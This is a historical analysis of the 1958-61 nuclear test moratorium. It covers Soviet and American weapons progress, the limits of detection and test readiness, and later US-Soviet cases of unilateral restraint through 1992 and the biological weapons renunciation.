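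The Panofsky panel still held this view in July 1961. It wrote that the United States would keep some technological superiority "for some time" if neither side tested, but that the two sides would probably approach the same general level fairly soon if both resumed. The Soviet Union also had a strong incentive to test because better warheads would help it build smaller, more mobile missile systems. The moratorium was therefore protecting an American lead, and the Soviet Union had more to gain if both sides resumed testing.

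The panel's agreement with the 1958 report is limited evidence for the forecast, because Bethe served on both panels and American scientists had had no known Soviet explosion to study since the autumn of 1958. They could not properly test the forecast until they had debris from the Soviet tests of 1961.

### What the Soviet series achieved

In their review, Bethe and colleagues found that the Soviet Union had a "highly sophisticated nuclear weapons technology". Twelve tests had yields between 1.5 and 5 megatons, which Soviet designers were now getting from lighter devices than before. Some devices repeated or resembled those of 1958, and at least two others were modest but significant improvements. Three left debris so different from the rest that Bethe's group had to treat them separately. The group wrote that the experiments should have given Soviet scientists "very solid knowledge" of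 how thermonuclear weapons work.

Soviet designers also made progress with smaller weapons. More than half of the small explosions from which American aircraft and stations had collected debris showed signs of boosting. The Soviet Union now had a variety of boosted bombs, possibly intended for battlefield use. But the review also found that Soviet designers would need more tests to match the United States in one class of light warheads. This finding deserves to be taken seriously because Foster and other scientists from the weapons laboratories helped write the review, and they had little professional reason to play down Soviet progress.

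The press gave a more alarming account. Time's *The Grimmest Meeting* reported that the Soviet tests had shown an ability to produce vastly more explosive energy per pound. It also said that the Soviet Union had made substantial progress towards a missile defence, a field in which the United States lagged. If true, this would have eroded the main American advantage. But the Soviet Union had started from behind, so its improvement, though real, did not necessarily put it in the lead.

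British and American technical experts made that distinction in December 1961, when Kennedy met Macmillan in Bermuda. According to the cable summarised by Burr and Montford, the experts agreed that the United States kept an overall nuclear advantage despite the Soviet series. But they warned that without American atmospheric tests, the Soviet Union could gain the overall advantage in two or three years, especially in anti-missile weapons. American atmospheric tests resumed about four months later.

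Missile defence worried many officials because a country that could stop incoming missiles might feel safe enough to attack. In April 1962 a group of American intelligence and political analysts judged that another Soviet test series was unlikely to produce a breakthrough. They thought the Soviet Union might make solid progress but could afford to defend only a few key centres, such as Moscow, and that the United States could add decoys to its missiles to confuse the defence.

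The United States also learned from its own 1962 tests. In May a submarine fired a Polaris missile with a live warhead, testing the weapon from launch to explosion. In July a 1.4-megaton explosion about 400 kilometres above the Pacific disturbed electrical equipment in Hawaii and created a belt of radiation that damaged satellites. The July test showed that the Panofsky panel had been right to warn that scientists might have overlooked some effects of nuclear explosions. The panel had thought big surprises in the design of strategic warheads very unlikely.

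The Soviet Union held an even larger series between August and December 1962. Gould (1963), in *Memorandum from Gould to the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense*, circulated an evaluation in which Bethe's group counted 11 explosions between 100 kilotons and a megaton, up from six in the 1961 series, and found considerable progress in the upper part of that range. But Soviet designers had not yet focused on these medium-sized weapons as intensively as American designers had. Both countries were testing by then, so any Soviet gains that autumn came from open competition rather than American restraint.

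### Who was ahead?

Which country was ahead in 1958 and 1962 depends partly on the measure. The United States led in yield for a given weight in most weapon classes in 1958 and was still ahead in 1962, though Soviet designers had narrowed the gap. In about July 1962, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told Kennedy that a complete test ban would probably favour the United States because it was already ahead in developing smaller, high-yield weapons. Burr and Montford note that this resembled the advice of 1958. McNamara had argued for resuming underground tests in 1961, so he was not simply repeating the views of scientists who had always wanted a ban.

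In 1958 the United States held the record for the largest explosion, set by its Bravo test, but the Soviet Union broke it in October 1961. The Soviet bomb revived American interest in very large weapons. Edward Teller, a leading advocate of testing, and his associates suggested studying yields of up to 1,000 megatons. But neither country needed a bomb so large that an aircraft could barely carry it.

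The number of weapons each side could deliver would have mattered more in a war. The historian Vladislav Zubok, writing for the Cold War International History Project, estimates that during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 the United States had at least nine times as many deliverable warheads as the Soviet Union. Khrushchev later wrote that foreign inspectors would have discovered that his country was "in a relatively weak position". The test moratorium could not have caused this gap or closed it quickly, because it did not limit weapons production or missiles.

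Soviet officials did not talk as if the moratorium had put them ahead. In September 1961 Igor Usatchev, a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations, told an American colleague that Moscow had resumed testing partly because the American weapons programme was more advanced. He said the United States had held more than 100 tests and the Soviet Union 70. Usatchev was defending an unpopular decision, so he had reason to make his country sound vulnerable. But the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, also thought Soviet leaders might believe their relative position had worsened.

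### Kennedy's verdict and the case against it

On 2 March 1962 Kennedy announced that the United States would resume atmospheric testing. He said the country now knew enough never to offer an uninspected moratorium again, citing the broken negotiations, the secret preparations and the advantages the Soviet Union had gained from a long series of tests.

Kennedy had good reason to be resentful. The Soviet government had continued to negotiate in Geneva for weeks after Khrushchev told his scientists to prepare. It then conducted atmospheric tests for two months and had the results well before the United States began its own atmospheric series. Without inspectors, Kennedy also could not rule out in 1961 that the Soviet Union had cheated in a worse way, by testing in secret during the moratorium. Even if it never did, his government had to plan for the possibility.

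His verdict is less convincing about who gained. The Soviet Union learned a great deal from testing, and without a moratorium it could have tested throughout 1959, 1960 and the first half of 1961. The United States would have tested too, but both Bethe's 1958 panel and the Panofsky panel expected continued competition to help the Soviet Union catch up. On their reasoning, the moratorium delayed Soviet progress by almost three years. The Soviet Union recovered some of that time with its tests in autumn 1961.

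The American experts may have been guessing, and American laboratories might have gained more than Soviet ones from three more years of testing. Much of the technical record is still secret, so nobody can reconstruct how the arms race would have gone without the moratorium. But even Brown, who wanted to resume testing, agreed in August 1961 that a delay of a few more months would probably have no substantial military effect. If the moratorium had seriously damaged the American position by then, he would have had good reason to say so.

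The Soviet Union gained a tactical advantage from the moratorium. Khrushchev chose to resume testing during the Berlin crisis, when he had a large series of tests ready and the United States did not. In April 1962, the analysts thought that the Soviet tests had brought political and psychological advantages, and recommended a political strategy in reply. This gain depended on the moratorium, because Khrushchev could not have surprised the United States if it had already been testing.

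There is no good evidence that the Soviet Union made a lasting strategic gain from the moratorium. Soviet designers improved their weapons, but the United States resumed testing before they could overtake it and still had the better warheads in most classes. The Soviet Union soon acquired enough intercontinental missiles to end American invulnerability, but the moratorium had never restricted missiles.

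## Why did the Soviet resumption come as a surprise, and how fast could the United States answer?

By 1961 the United States had placed instruments around the Soviet Union to detect the ground shaking, air pressure waves, radio pulses and radioactive debris from nuclear explosions. Preparing for a test produces none of these. To learn that a test was coming, American officials needed intelligence about people, equipment and orders, which was much harder to get.

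### What the instruments could detect

*Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21* describes what the American network could do in the spring of 1961. James Fisk chaired a panel of scientists and officials that included Bethe, Brown and Panofsky, and John McCloy was Kennedy's adviser on disarmament.

The network worked best against explosions in the open air. If the Soviet Union set off an explosion of five kilotons or more between the ground and an altitude of 10 kilometres, the network had a 60 to 90 percent chance of detecting it and identifying it as nuclear. Identification required a sample of the debris, which might be impossible to get from explosions between 10 and 30 kilometres up. Above 30 to 50 kilometres, the network could detect essentially nothing. It might also miss an explosion of a few hundred kilotons far from its stations.

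The test-ban report that Killian had forwarded in March 1958 proposed filling such gaps with about 70 stations inside the Soviet Union and China. Mobile teams would have immediate access to suspicious places, and aircraft would occasionally fly over both countries, sometimes to collect debris.

Underground tests were the hardest to identify. The network could usually detect a Soviet underground explosion larger than 5 to 10 kilotons, but seismologists knew no way to confirm from seismic waves alone that it was a nuclear explosion rather than an earthquake. They could recognise some earthquakes, but only a site inspection might settle the remaining cases. Even with the control posts proposed at Geneva, inspectors would have had to search an area of 200 to 500 square kilometres.

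### Why the underground threshold rose

In 1958 the Conference of Experts in Geneva put the threshold for detecting underground explosions at five kilotons. Data from Hardtack II, a series of American underground tests held that autumn, later unsettled the talks. Air Force analysts concluded that earthquakes were harder to recognise and that many more of them than expected were as strong as a small nuclear explosion. In February 1960 the United States therefore proposed to ban underground tests only above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, or about 20 kilotons, four times the experts' threshold.

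The analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet scientists correctly challenged the figures, and even some Air Force scientists had doubts. But according to Burr and Montford, the work was so secret that it took several years for a review to find the mistake.

A second difficulty was that a tester might be able to muffle an explosion by setting it off in a very large underground cavity. Albert Latter calculated this effect as a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. An explosion surrounded closely by rock crushes it and sends out strong seismic waves. If the cavity is big enough, the blast spreads out and loses pressure before it reaches the walls, so much less energy passes into the ground.

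Muffling could make an underground explosion much harder to detect. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him in July 1959 that a 100-kiloton explosion muffled by a factor of 200 would look like half a kiloton. By the inflated estimates of the time, the Soviet Union had about 1,700 seismic events of that size a year. Fisk's panel estimated that two years after construction began, the Geneva system would have an even chance of locating an ordinary underground explosion of 4 to 16 kilotons in the least favourable parts of the Soviet Union. With full muffling, which the panel put at a factor of 300, the explosion would have to be 1.2 to 4.8 megatons for the same chance.

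The panel warned that this calculation ignored whether anyone could build the cavity or afford it. Another group of scientists had estimated that muffling just 10 kilotons would take a hole of about a million cubic metres, costing two to four million dollars. McCloy thought the difficulties of digging it "almost insurmountable". Brown, who advised the American delegation in Geneva, reported in December 1959 that digging such a hole would be much easier than people had thought. He wrote that Soviet scientists accepted the theory in private but denied it in the formal sessions.

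These arguments dominated the negotiations over inspection, but the danger they concerned did not arise in 1961. The Soviet Union announced its tests and held most of them in the atmosphere, where the American detection network was strongest, so better seismometers would not have given earlier warning.

### Why preparation was hard to see

The moratorium promises did not cover test preparations, so the Soviet Union did not have to explain work at its test sites, which foreigners could not visit. Fisk reported that over the previous twelve years intelligence sources had sometimes alerted the network to the general place and time of Soviet test preparations. His panel expected such warnings to be harder to get if the Soviet Union was trying to hide a test. It rated the ability to detect preparations as "poor-to-good" and said policymakers could not expect to learn the time and exact place of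 a secret test in advance.

Even visible preparations could have an innocent purpose, as American work in Nevada shows. Three programmes kept the test site busy during the moratorium: Vela Uniform, which studied how to detect underground explosions; Plowshare, which explored using nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals; and Rover, which worked on nuclear rockets. The fullest account is by William Ogle, who directed the Los Alamos tests in Nevada in 1961 and then ran the scientific side of the 1962 Pacific tests. In *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), he writes that by August 1961 the United States had built some eight or ten underground sites that could take a full-scale nuclear explosion, under the guise of readiness, Vela Uniform or research on weapons effects.

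In June 1961 the manager of the test site charged work on Livermore's tunnels to the Vela budget. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought the government should go further. He had written in May that, with so much going on for Vela and Plowshare, it ought to be possible to deepen a few holes and get some electronics ready "under this convenient umbrella".

In February 1961 Glenn Seaborg, who was about to become chairman of the AEC, warned that taking extra measurements during the Vela explosions might make the United States look as if it was trying to get round the moratorium. In March the American delegation offered to let the Soviet Union inspect the nuclear devices for Vela and Plowshare. Inspections would have shown that the explosions were not tests of new weapons, but they would also have limited both programmes to obsolete designs.

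Aerial photographs might have helped, but American flights over the Soviet Union ended when a U-2 was shot down in May 1960. American satellites began returning photographs that August. These could show a new road, a drilling rig or unusual traffic at an airfield, but not what designers were doing indoors or whether Khrushchev had given an order. They would also be less useful for spotting preparations for an airdrop than for an underground test, which needs a shaft or tunnel. The 50-megaton bomb was dropped from an aircraft, and its designers had started work on it only in mid-July 1961.

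### The warnings of 1960 and 1961

American officials had good reason to think the Soviet Union might resume testing. The 1957 intelligence estimate had foreseen an open denunciation of a moratorium, and in July 1961 the Panofsky panel described strong military reasons for the Soviet Union to test. But neither warning included a date, and much of the discussion in Washington was about whether the Soviet Union was already testing in secret. In April 1961 Allen Dulles said it would be a "matter of luck" whether American intelligence detected a small Soviet test.

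Khrushchev gave the clearest hint that the Soviets might resume testing. According to Ogle, he complained to McCloy at the end of July that people around him, especially the scientists, were pressing him to test, and all the more because of Berlin. He said the scientists wanted a 100-megaton bomb and already had rockets to lift it, but needed to test the bomb itself. Khrushchev claimed that he had put off the decision so far, and that he had cheered the scientists up by telling them the United States would resume testing, which would free them to test their own bomb.

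Khrushchev had told his scientists by 10 July of the decision to resume testing. His account was accurate about the motive and the bomb, but it falsely indicated that he had not yet decided. Like his assurances in Vienna, it also suggested that he was waiting for the Americans to test first.

Many Americans thought about the problem in the same way. Senator Hubert Humphrey argued that summer that the Soviet Union wanted to drive the United States into testing so that the Soviets could test freely. In early August Kennedy asked members of the Panofsky panel whether they would still favour testing first if the Soviet Union was not testing in secret and would answer American underground tests with tests in the atmosphere. Panofsky and Bradbury said no, and Foster said yes. McCloy thought the decision could wait until the new year without harming national security. Kennedy's question was sensible,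 but it left out the possibility that Khrushchev would resume testing first.

On 28 August the Soviet Union broadcast a warning to aircraft to stay out of an area over Siberia. It announced two days later that it would resume testing, and the first explosion came two days after that. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen recalled that the president was angry at the Soviet government and at himself for believing it. Kennedy had known that a resumption was possible, but he was surprised by its timing and by Khrushchev going first.

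### Two weeks to an underground test

The United States resumed testing with an underground explosion in Nevada on 15 September, two weeks after the Soviet Union did. It could respond so quickly partly because of the tunnels and partly because it still had many of the people who knew how to run a test.

At Livermore, the number of people working directly on testing fell from 350 during the 1958 Pacific series to about 150 by 1959. But the laboratories later rebuilt their testing teams, and some contractors kept experienced staff by giving them other work. The four colleagues who completed Ogle's book after his death in 1984 wrote that the United States was somewhat better prepared in September 1961 than it would have been a year or more earlier. They attributed this to luck, because the teams had stayed together for reasons other than planning for a resumption.

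The United States could have responded more strongly if it had prepared more openly. From May 1961 the laboratories and the AEC tried to prepare for testing without attracting attention. General Austin Betts, who directed the AEC's weapons work, warned that disclosure of the preparations might suggest that the United States "is not negotiating in good faith at Geneva". In June the AEC approved limited work, on condition that as few people as possible took part. Betts reported that the Nevada site was not ready to begin testing at short notice. He could think of no way to drill the vertical holes that Los Alamos wanted without attracting attention.

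On 8 July reporters toured the Nevada site and published stories about the tunnels. John Foster, by then director of Livermore, argued that secrecy no longer justified holding back. Betts replied that his instructions were still to do nothing that the press could pick up. Norman Ramsey, a physicist who advised the AEC, thought that if the world learned of the drilling, it would conclude that the United States was serious, and the Geneva talks would not suffer.

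The cautious view prevailed until the Soviet announcement. At the end of August the AEC had authorised no vertical drilling and had not ordered the special cable that carried measurements from an underground explosion. Two weeks earlier, Betts had estimated that the site could handle only about four tests with reasonable assurance of useful data.

On 31 August Betts told the laboratories that they could now prepare without the unusual secrecy. He wanted a test by 14 September and said meeting that date mattered more than the data. Bradbury replied that his senior staff thought the procedure "appears insane". He wrote that it would be a national blunder if the Soviet announcement trapped the United States into testing first. The Soviet Union set off its first explosion the same day, which removed that worry.

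Livermore had to extend a tunnel for its device. On 1 September the site manager expected the basic construction to take until mid-October, but crews finished digging within a week. Los Alamos had a device ready even sooner. But Kennedy did not want two tests on one day, and he chose Livermore's first because observers outside the site were more likely to notice it. Los Alamos had to wait until 16 September.

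The two weeks therefore measure how quickly the United States could make a political gesture, but are a much weaker guide to how soon it could learn something useful. Betts planned only 15 tests by mid-February 1962, which would cost the AEC about $35 million, and cable remained scarce.

### Eight months to the atmosphere

American atmospheric tests resumed on 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the first Soviet explosion. No program like Vela or Plowshare had kept people and equipment together for large tests in the Pacific. The military had stopped planning for atmospheric tests in January 1960, and the AEC had convinced itself that no government would permit them again. During the moratorium the United States largely dismantled its Pacific test site, and on 30 June 1961, two months before the Soviet announcement, it disbanded the military task force that ran the tests there.

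The task force set up to prepare a new test series had 12,000 men, 100 planes and 40 ships, according to Time. Ogle told the magazine that such an operation normally took two years to set up, and that the task force was cutting corners on organisation and bookkeeping but not on safety.

A smaller response could have come sooner. In early September 1961 the AEC's general manager, Alvin Luedecke, reported that small atmospheric tests in Nevada might be possible within a few weeks, and larger ones overseas after at least three months. He did not recommend a crash effort. Seaborg, by then chairman of the AEC, also pointed out that an almost immediate American test would be politically damaging, because it would seem to prove the Soviet government's public claim that the United States had never stopped preparing.

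Kennedy also hesitated because atmospheric tests would spread fallout and let Moscow share the blame, so technical limits explain only part of the delay. Luedecke's three-month estimate covered only firing the first large device. The full series that the laboratories and armed forces wanted would have taken longer, even if Kennedy had approved it in September.

Finding a site also took time. American officials did not want to return to Eniwetok, their old Pacific test site, and preferred Christmas Island, a British possession in the central Pacific. When Kennedy asked for it in Bermuda on 21 December, Macmillan said that his cabinet would have to decide. In January Macmillan proposed that the leaders try again for disarmament and a test ban. He did not make clear whether the Americans could have the island only if that attempt failed. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, advised Kennedy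 to reject any link between the use of the island and the new attempt.

By 28 January General Alfred Starbird, the commander of the task force, had almost given up on the island as a main test site. He thought it would take four or five months to prepare, even if Britain agreed at once. He was too pessimistic, since the tests there began about eleven weeks after the White House announced Britain's agreement on 8 February. British hesitation was an obstacle, but probably not the main cause of the delay. The AEC had instructed its representatives to tell the British that the decision to test did not depend on the island, and Kennedy did not announce his decision until March.

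The United States took eight months to answer, which was soon enough if the experts at Bermuda were right that the Soviet Union would need two or three years to gain an overall advantage. But they could not be sure how fast Soviet designers would progress.

### Safeguard C

After 1961 Kennedy wanted some protection against preparations for testing as well as tests. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported early in 1962 that he would insist on inspections to detect Soviet preparations. Such a rule would have been hard to write. In Nevada in 1961, for example, inspectors would have had to decide whether a tunnel dug for seismic research was also preparation for weapons tests.

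Another solution was for the United States to stay ready to test. Kennedy said in March 1962 that his government had studied this thoroughly and found it impossible. He argued that a free society could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never take place, or keep its laboratories on standby waiting for another country to break an agreement.

In 1963 Kennedy's administration nevertheless promised to try to stay ready to resume testing. That year's treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and the US military leadership would not support it without four safeguards. Three called for a vigorous programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories and better monitoring of other countries. The other, Safeguard C, required the United States to remain able to resume the banned kinds of test promptly. Kennedy clarified his policy on the safeguards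 in a letter to two Senate leaders on 10 September 1963, which is included in a congressional hearing record.

The United States backed its plans with equipment and staff. The Air Force provided several NC-135 aircraft as flying laboratories to measure explosions, modified B-52 bombers to drop test devices, and kept a fleet of planes to sample the debris. A special unit in New Mexico maintained the necessary skills and held occasional realistic exercises with laboratory staff, many of whom had taken part in the 1962 tests. The programme tied up aircraft, money and skilled people for an operation the government hoped never to carry out.

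That cost became harder to justify as a resumption seemed less likely. The AEC eventually cut contractor support by about half and ended the joint exercises. It also decided not to buy new instruments until there was a decision to test, which would have lengthened the delay the programme was meant to shorten. Equipment became obsolete, experienced people left, and even supporters in the Senate turned to other matters. In 1975 the Air Force withdrew its support and President Gerald Ford removed the word "promptly" from the safeguard. The programme was effectively over after about 12 years.

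Ogle's colleagues, two of whom had worked on Safeguard C, concluded that people and equipment stay ready only if they have useful, closely related work to do. They had an interest in this conclusion, because they had spent their careers in weapons testing and used the same history to argue against a complete test ban. But what happened in 1961 supports it. Nevada, where other projects had kept crews busy, was ready within two weeks, while the Pacific organisation had to start almost from nothing.

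One objection to standing readiness is that the other side may mistake it for preparation to test. Betts and Seaborg both feared this in 1961, and with reason. The Soviet announcement of 30 August claimed that the United States was on the verge of underground testing and only waiting for a pretext. The claim exaggerated Kennedy's intentions, but the Americans had been preparing in secret.

Safeguard C was less open to that charge because the United States had announced it before the treaty took effect. Still, the aircraft were rehearsing tests that the treaty prohibited, and a suspicious observer could not have told a drill from the first stage of a breakout. Ogle's colleagues say the programme ended because it lost funding and interest, and they do not mention any Soviet protest.

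## Has one-sided restraint been returned or exploited in other arms cases?

Kennedy concluded from the events of 1961 that the United States should never again accept a moratorium without inspection. The American psychologist Charles Osgood was more hopeful about restraint. In October 1961, during the Soviet tests, he spoke to Tocsin, a Harvard student disarmament group. According to the student newspaper's report, *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he argued that the great powers' habit of answering each other's military moves might also help them wind down the arms race.

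Five later cases, all between Washington and Moscow, offer some evidence on whether he was right. In three of them, one side showed restraint and the other reciprocated. In the fourth, the United States refused to join a Soviet test halt in 1985. In the fifth, the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in the 1970s and secretly broke it.

### Two theories of restraint

Osgood called his method graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. A government announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule without waiting for a promise in return, and invites its rival to match it. If the rival does, the government makes a larger concession. If the rival takes advantage, the government answers firmly but leaves the invitation open. No single step should leave the country unable to defend itself. Sarah Bidgood, a scholar of nuclear diplomacy, notes in her 2021 article *Just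 GRIT and Bear It* that Osgood emphasized this kind of safeguard much more when he restated his criteria in 1980.

The security dilemma leads to a gloomier forecast. Governments cannot be sure of each other's intentions, so each arms itself for protection. This makes the other feel less safe, and it arms too, even if neither wanted an advantage. A government that stops first is exposed if its rival carries on, and a rival that suspects a trick has a reason to carry on. On this view, governments will rarely hold back first unless they give up little by doing so, and their rivals will doubt them and continue in secret where nobody can check.

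Both theories can explain almost any outcome afterwards. If a rival ignores a concession, Osgood's supporters can say that it needed more time. If the rival returns the concession, a sceptic can say that neither side gave up anything it wanted. The most useful cases are therefore the ones where the rival had something to lose by stopping. The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, whom Bidgood cites, raises a related objection to GRIT, arguing that a rival that behaves well over small steps may not do so when the stakes are higher, and that its temptation to cheat grows as the stakes rise.

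### Kennedy's pledge of June 1963

On 10 June 1963, Kennedy (1963) promised in *American University Commencement* that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He also announced that talks on a full test ban would soon begin in Moscow. The United States was ahead in most kinds of warhead, though not in the very largest. It had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn and could still test underground, so it gave up little for the time being. It could also detect most Soviet atmospheric tests.

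Khrushchev answered on 2 July. According to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003), he withdrew an earlier offer to allow two or three inspections a year, but said he could now accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which would need no inspections. He had rejected an atmospheric ban in September 1961, when his own tests had just begun. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and agreed on a treaty in ten days. The three governments signed it on 5 August, eight weeks after the speech.

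The sequence resembles what Osgood recommended, and Bidgood counts it as an example of GRIT. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. There is less evidence that Kennedy was following Osgood. Kennedy's papers list a copy of Osgood's book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, which a man in Michigan had sent, but that does not show that Kennedy read it.

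The exchange had also begun before the speech. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous October. In December, Khrushchev had dropped his absolute opposition to inspections, and he had accepted the proposal for talks in Moscow before Kennedy spoke. He was also quarrelling with China, which was working on its own bomb. According to Burr and Montford, Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate the Chinese. The pledge probably helped two governments reach a bargain that each already had reasons to want.

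Some American officials thought the Soviet Union would gain more than the United States from a nuclear test ban. *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone* warned that a ban would preserve a Soviet lead in weapons of 13 to 100 megatons. *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* argued that even without cheating, the limited ban would harm the United States more, because Soviet scientists probably already knew things about very large explosions and missile defence that Americans had yet to learn. The Joint Chiefs feared secret Soviet work on small weapons, and their *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* stated that only energetic testing "in all environments" could secure American superiority.

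Kennedy won their support by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests. The treaty let both sides test underground openly, which also weakened the argument about secret Soviet tests. Both did so for decades, and Burr and Montford think the treaty even contributed to the arms race by making such tests routine. Khrushchev returned Kennedy's restraint, but the treaty didn't require either side to stop improving its weapons.

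### Gorbachev's test halt, 1985 to 1987

In July 1985, four months after taking power, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests on 6 August and would extend the halt beyond the end of the year if the United States stopped too. The United States refused. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, Bidgood and Revill (2026) count more than 20 American tests during the Soviet halt, which ended in February 1987.

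Officials in Washington remembered the earlier moratorium, and many were determined "never to be taken in again", according to Jack Matlock, who later became ambassador in Moscow. Some also believed the Soviet Union had held unusually many tests just before stopping, as it had before its suspension of March 1958. President Ronald Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had finished their tests and that a mutual halt would prevent the United States from catching up. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan privately one day and announced the halt publicly the next, which Matlock took as a sign that Moscow did not expect agreement.

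Verification was one of the main objections the United States raised in public. In December 1985 Gorbachev offered to admit American inspectors if the United States joined the halt. This was a concession, since the Soviet government had resisted such visits for 25 years, according to Time. Reagan countered by inviting Soviet experts to Nevada to measure an American explosion, which would help verify limits on the size of tests but would not end testing.

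Better inspection would probably not have changed Reagan's answer. The United States was developing a new generation of accurate nuclear weapons, while Soviet modernisation had slowed. Reagan was also committed to the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence plan, and some of his officials suspected, with some reason, that Gorbachev wanted to obstruct it. A Soviet paper for the 1986 Reykjavik summit described how limits on testing could hold back American work on directed-energy and space weapons. In December 1985 Reagan concluded that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security.

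Gorbachev kept extending the halt. In March 1986 he promised not to test until the next American explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Extend A-Test Ban--as Long as U.S. Refrains*. The United States tested again in April, but he renewed the halt in May. According to an American analysis in the Reagan Library, he twice went on television to reassure Soviet citizens who had written in alarm about halting tests while the Americans continued. When he extended the halt again in August, he called the decision "as much political as military", as the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* reported.

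By the end of 1986, Gorbachev's senior officials wanted to end the moratorium. A secret note to the Communist Party's Central Committee, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), counted 23 American tests during the halt and warned that further abstention "might cause harm to our security". The officials, who included the defence minister, still valued the halt's political benefits. They proposed waiting for the first American test of 1987 and then testing only about as often as before the halt, to avoid spoiling the good impression. The accompanying draft, *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee Resolution* (1986), gave the military a week to submit plans for the new tests. The United States tested in early February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed later that month.

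The Soviet halt gave American laboratories a lead of a year and a half of experiments. But in the Soviet note, people who wanted to resume testing mentioned only possible harm. The United States was open about what it was doing, and Gorbachev could end the halt whenever the disadvantage became too great.

Supporters of GRIT say the halt brought results later. Bidgood and Revill cite scholars who think Gorbachev's persistence wore down Western suspicion. Experts from both sides met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987. In 1988 they measured explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 the two countries ratified two 1970s treaties limiting the size of underground explosions. The halt may well have helped, but Reagan had been proposing visits to test sites since 1984. Nothing in the following three years amounted to a matching halt.

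### The nuclear withdrawals of autumn 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. It would also take its bombers off alert and cancel several new missiles. Bush invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps but said he would go ahead regardless. Eight days later, Gorbachev promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and nuclear mines, take weapons off ships and stand down more than 500 long-range missiles. Bush announced further cuts in January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, announced more Russian cuts the next day.

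In this case the stronger side went first. It could see ships and missile silos by satellite, but neither side could inspect the other's warhead stores or count the warheads the other had destroyed. The Soviet leader still responded without waiting for inspection arrangements, and the two countries never turned the cuts in short-range weapons into a treaty.

Bush acted mainly because he feared that Moscow might lose control of its weapons. In August a group of Soviet officials had detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power. The coup failed within days, but Bush wanted Soviet warheads in safer places before the country fell apart. He also wanted to save money, and many of the American weapons had few defenders left. The US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear missiles from surface ships, and Bush's national security adviser privately called one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible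 program".

The Soviet government was short of money too. An official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. Bidgood and Revill suggest that such savings may have helped win over senior officials who doubted the American offer, though the estimate is dated 16 October, 11 days after Gorbachev's speech. Officials also considered scrapping all the country's nuclear bombers, but the defence minister, a former air force officer, refused.

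Bidgood treats Bush's initiative as another example of GRIT, and it did follow Osgood's recommended form. Bush announced it, promised to carry it out whatever the Soviets did, and invited a reply. But Osgood meant the method to create trust between enemies, and in 1991 a good deal of trust already existed. The two governments had signed a major treaty on long-range weapons in July and had worked together against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Bush and Gorbachev had known each other since 1985, and Bush telephoned him before going on television. Both leaders were also giving up little that their countries still wanted.

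### The test halts of 1991 and 1992

In his speech of 5 October 1991, Gorbachev also announced a one-year halt to nuclear tests, which Yeltsin later extended. The offer was much the same as in 1985, but this time it led to an American halt a year later. The physicist Frank von Hippel, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, says the Soviet halt prompted members of both parties in Congress to propose a law stopping American tests. Bush signed the law on 2 October 1992. According to Bidgood and Revill, the United States has kept to the halt ever since.

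Von Hippel had worked for a test ban, so he may give the Soviet halt more credit than it deserves. The end of the Cold War had made new warheads less urgent in any case. Still, the comparison with 1985 is useful because the Soviet offer had changed so little. By 1991 the United States had largely completed the military build-up that Reagan began, and relations with Moscow were far better. Pressure to stop testing also came through Congress, whereas in 1985 the decision had rested with a president who wanted to test.

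Verification was easier than in 1961 but still imperfect. Burr and Montford write that by 2003 monitors had a high probability of detecting explosions above one kiloton anywhere. In 1996 the five oldest nuclear powers signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it has never come into force. The United States continued its halt even after India and Pakistan, which did not sign, tested in 1998.

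### The renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence, such as vaccines. American scientists had shown in extensive tests that the weapons could work on a large scale, but the armed forces held only a small stock. Nixon's science advisers thought the weapons slow, unpredictable and of little use on a battlefield, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. He was also under pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. He kept the chemical weapons, which his government considered more useful.

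To show that it meant what it said, the United States began destroying its stocks and converting its laboratories in 1971. The press reported on the work, and the Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to visit a converted site. These steps cost more and were harder to reverse than a pause in testing. But outsiders had no comparable access to Soviet laboratories, and defensive research uses many of the same organisms and much of the equipment used in weapons research.

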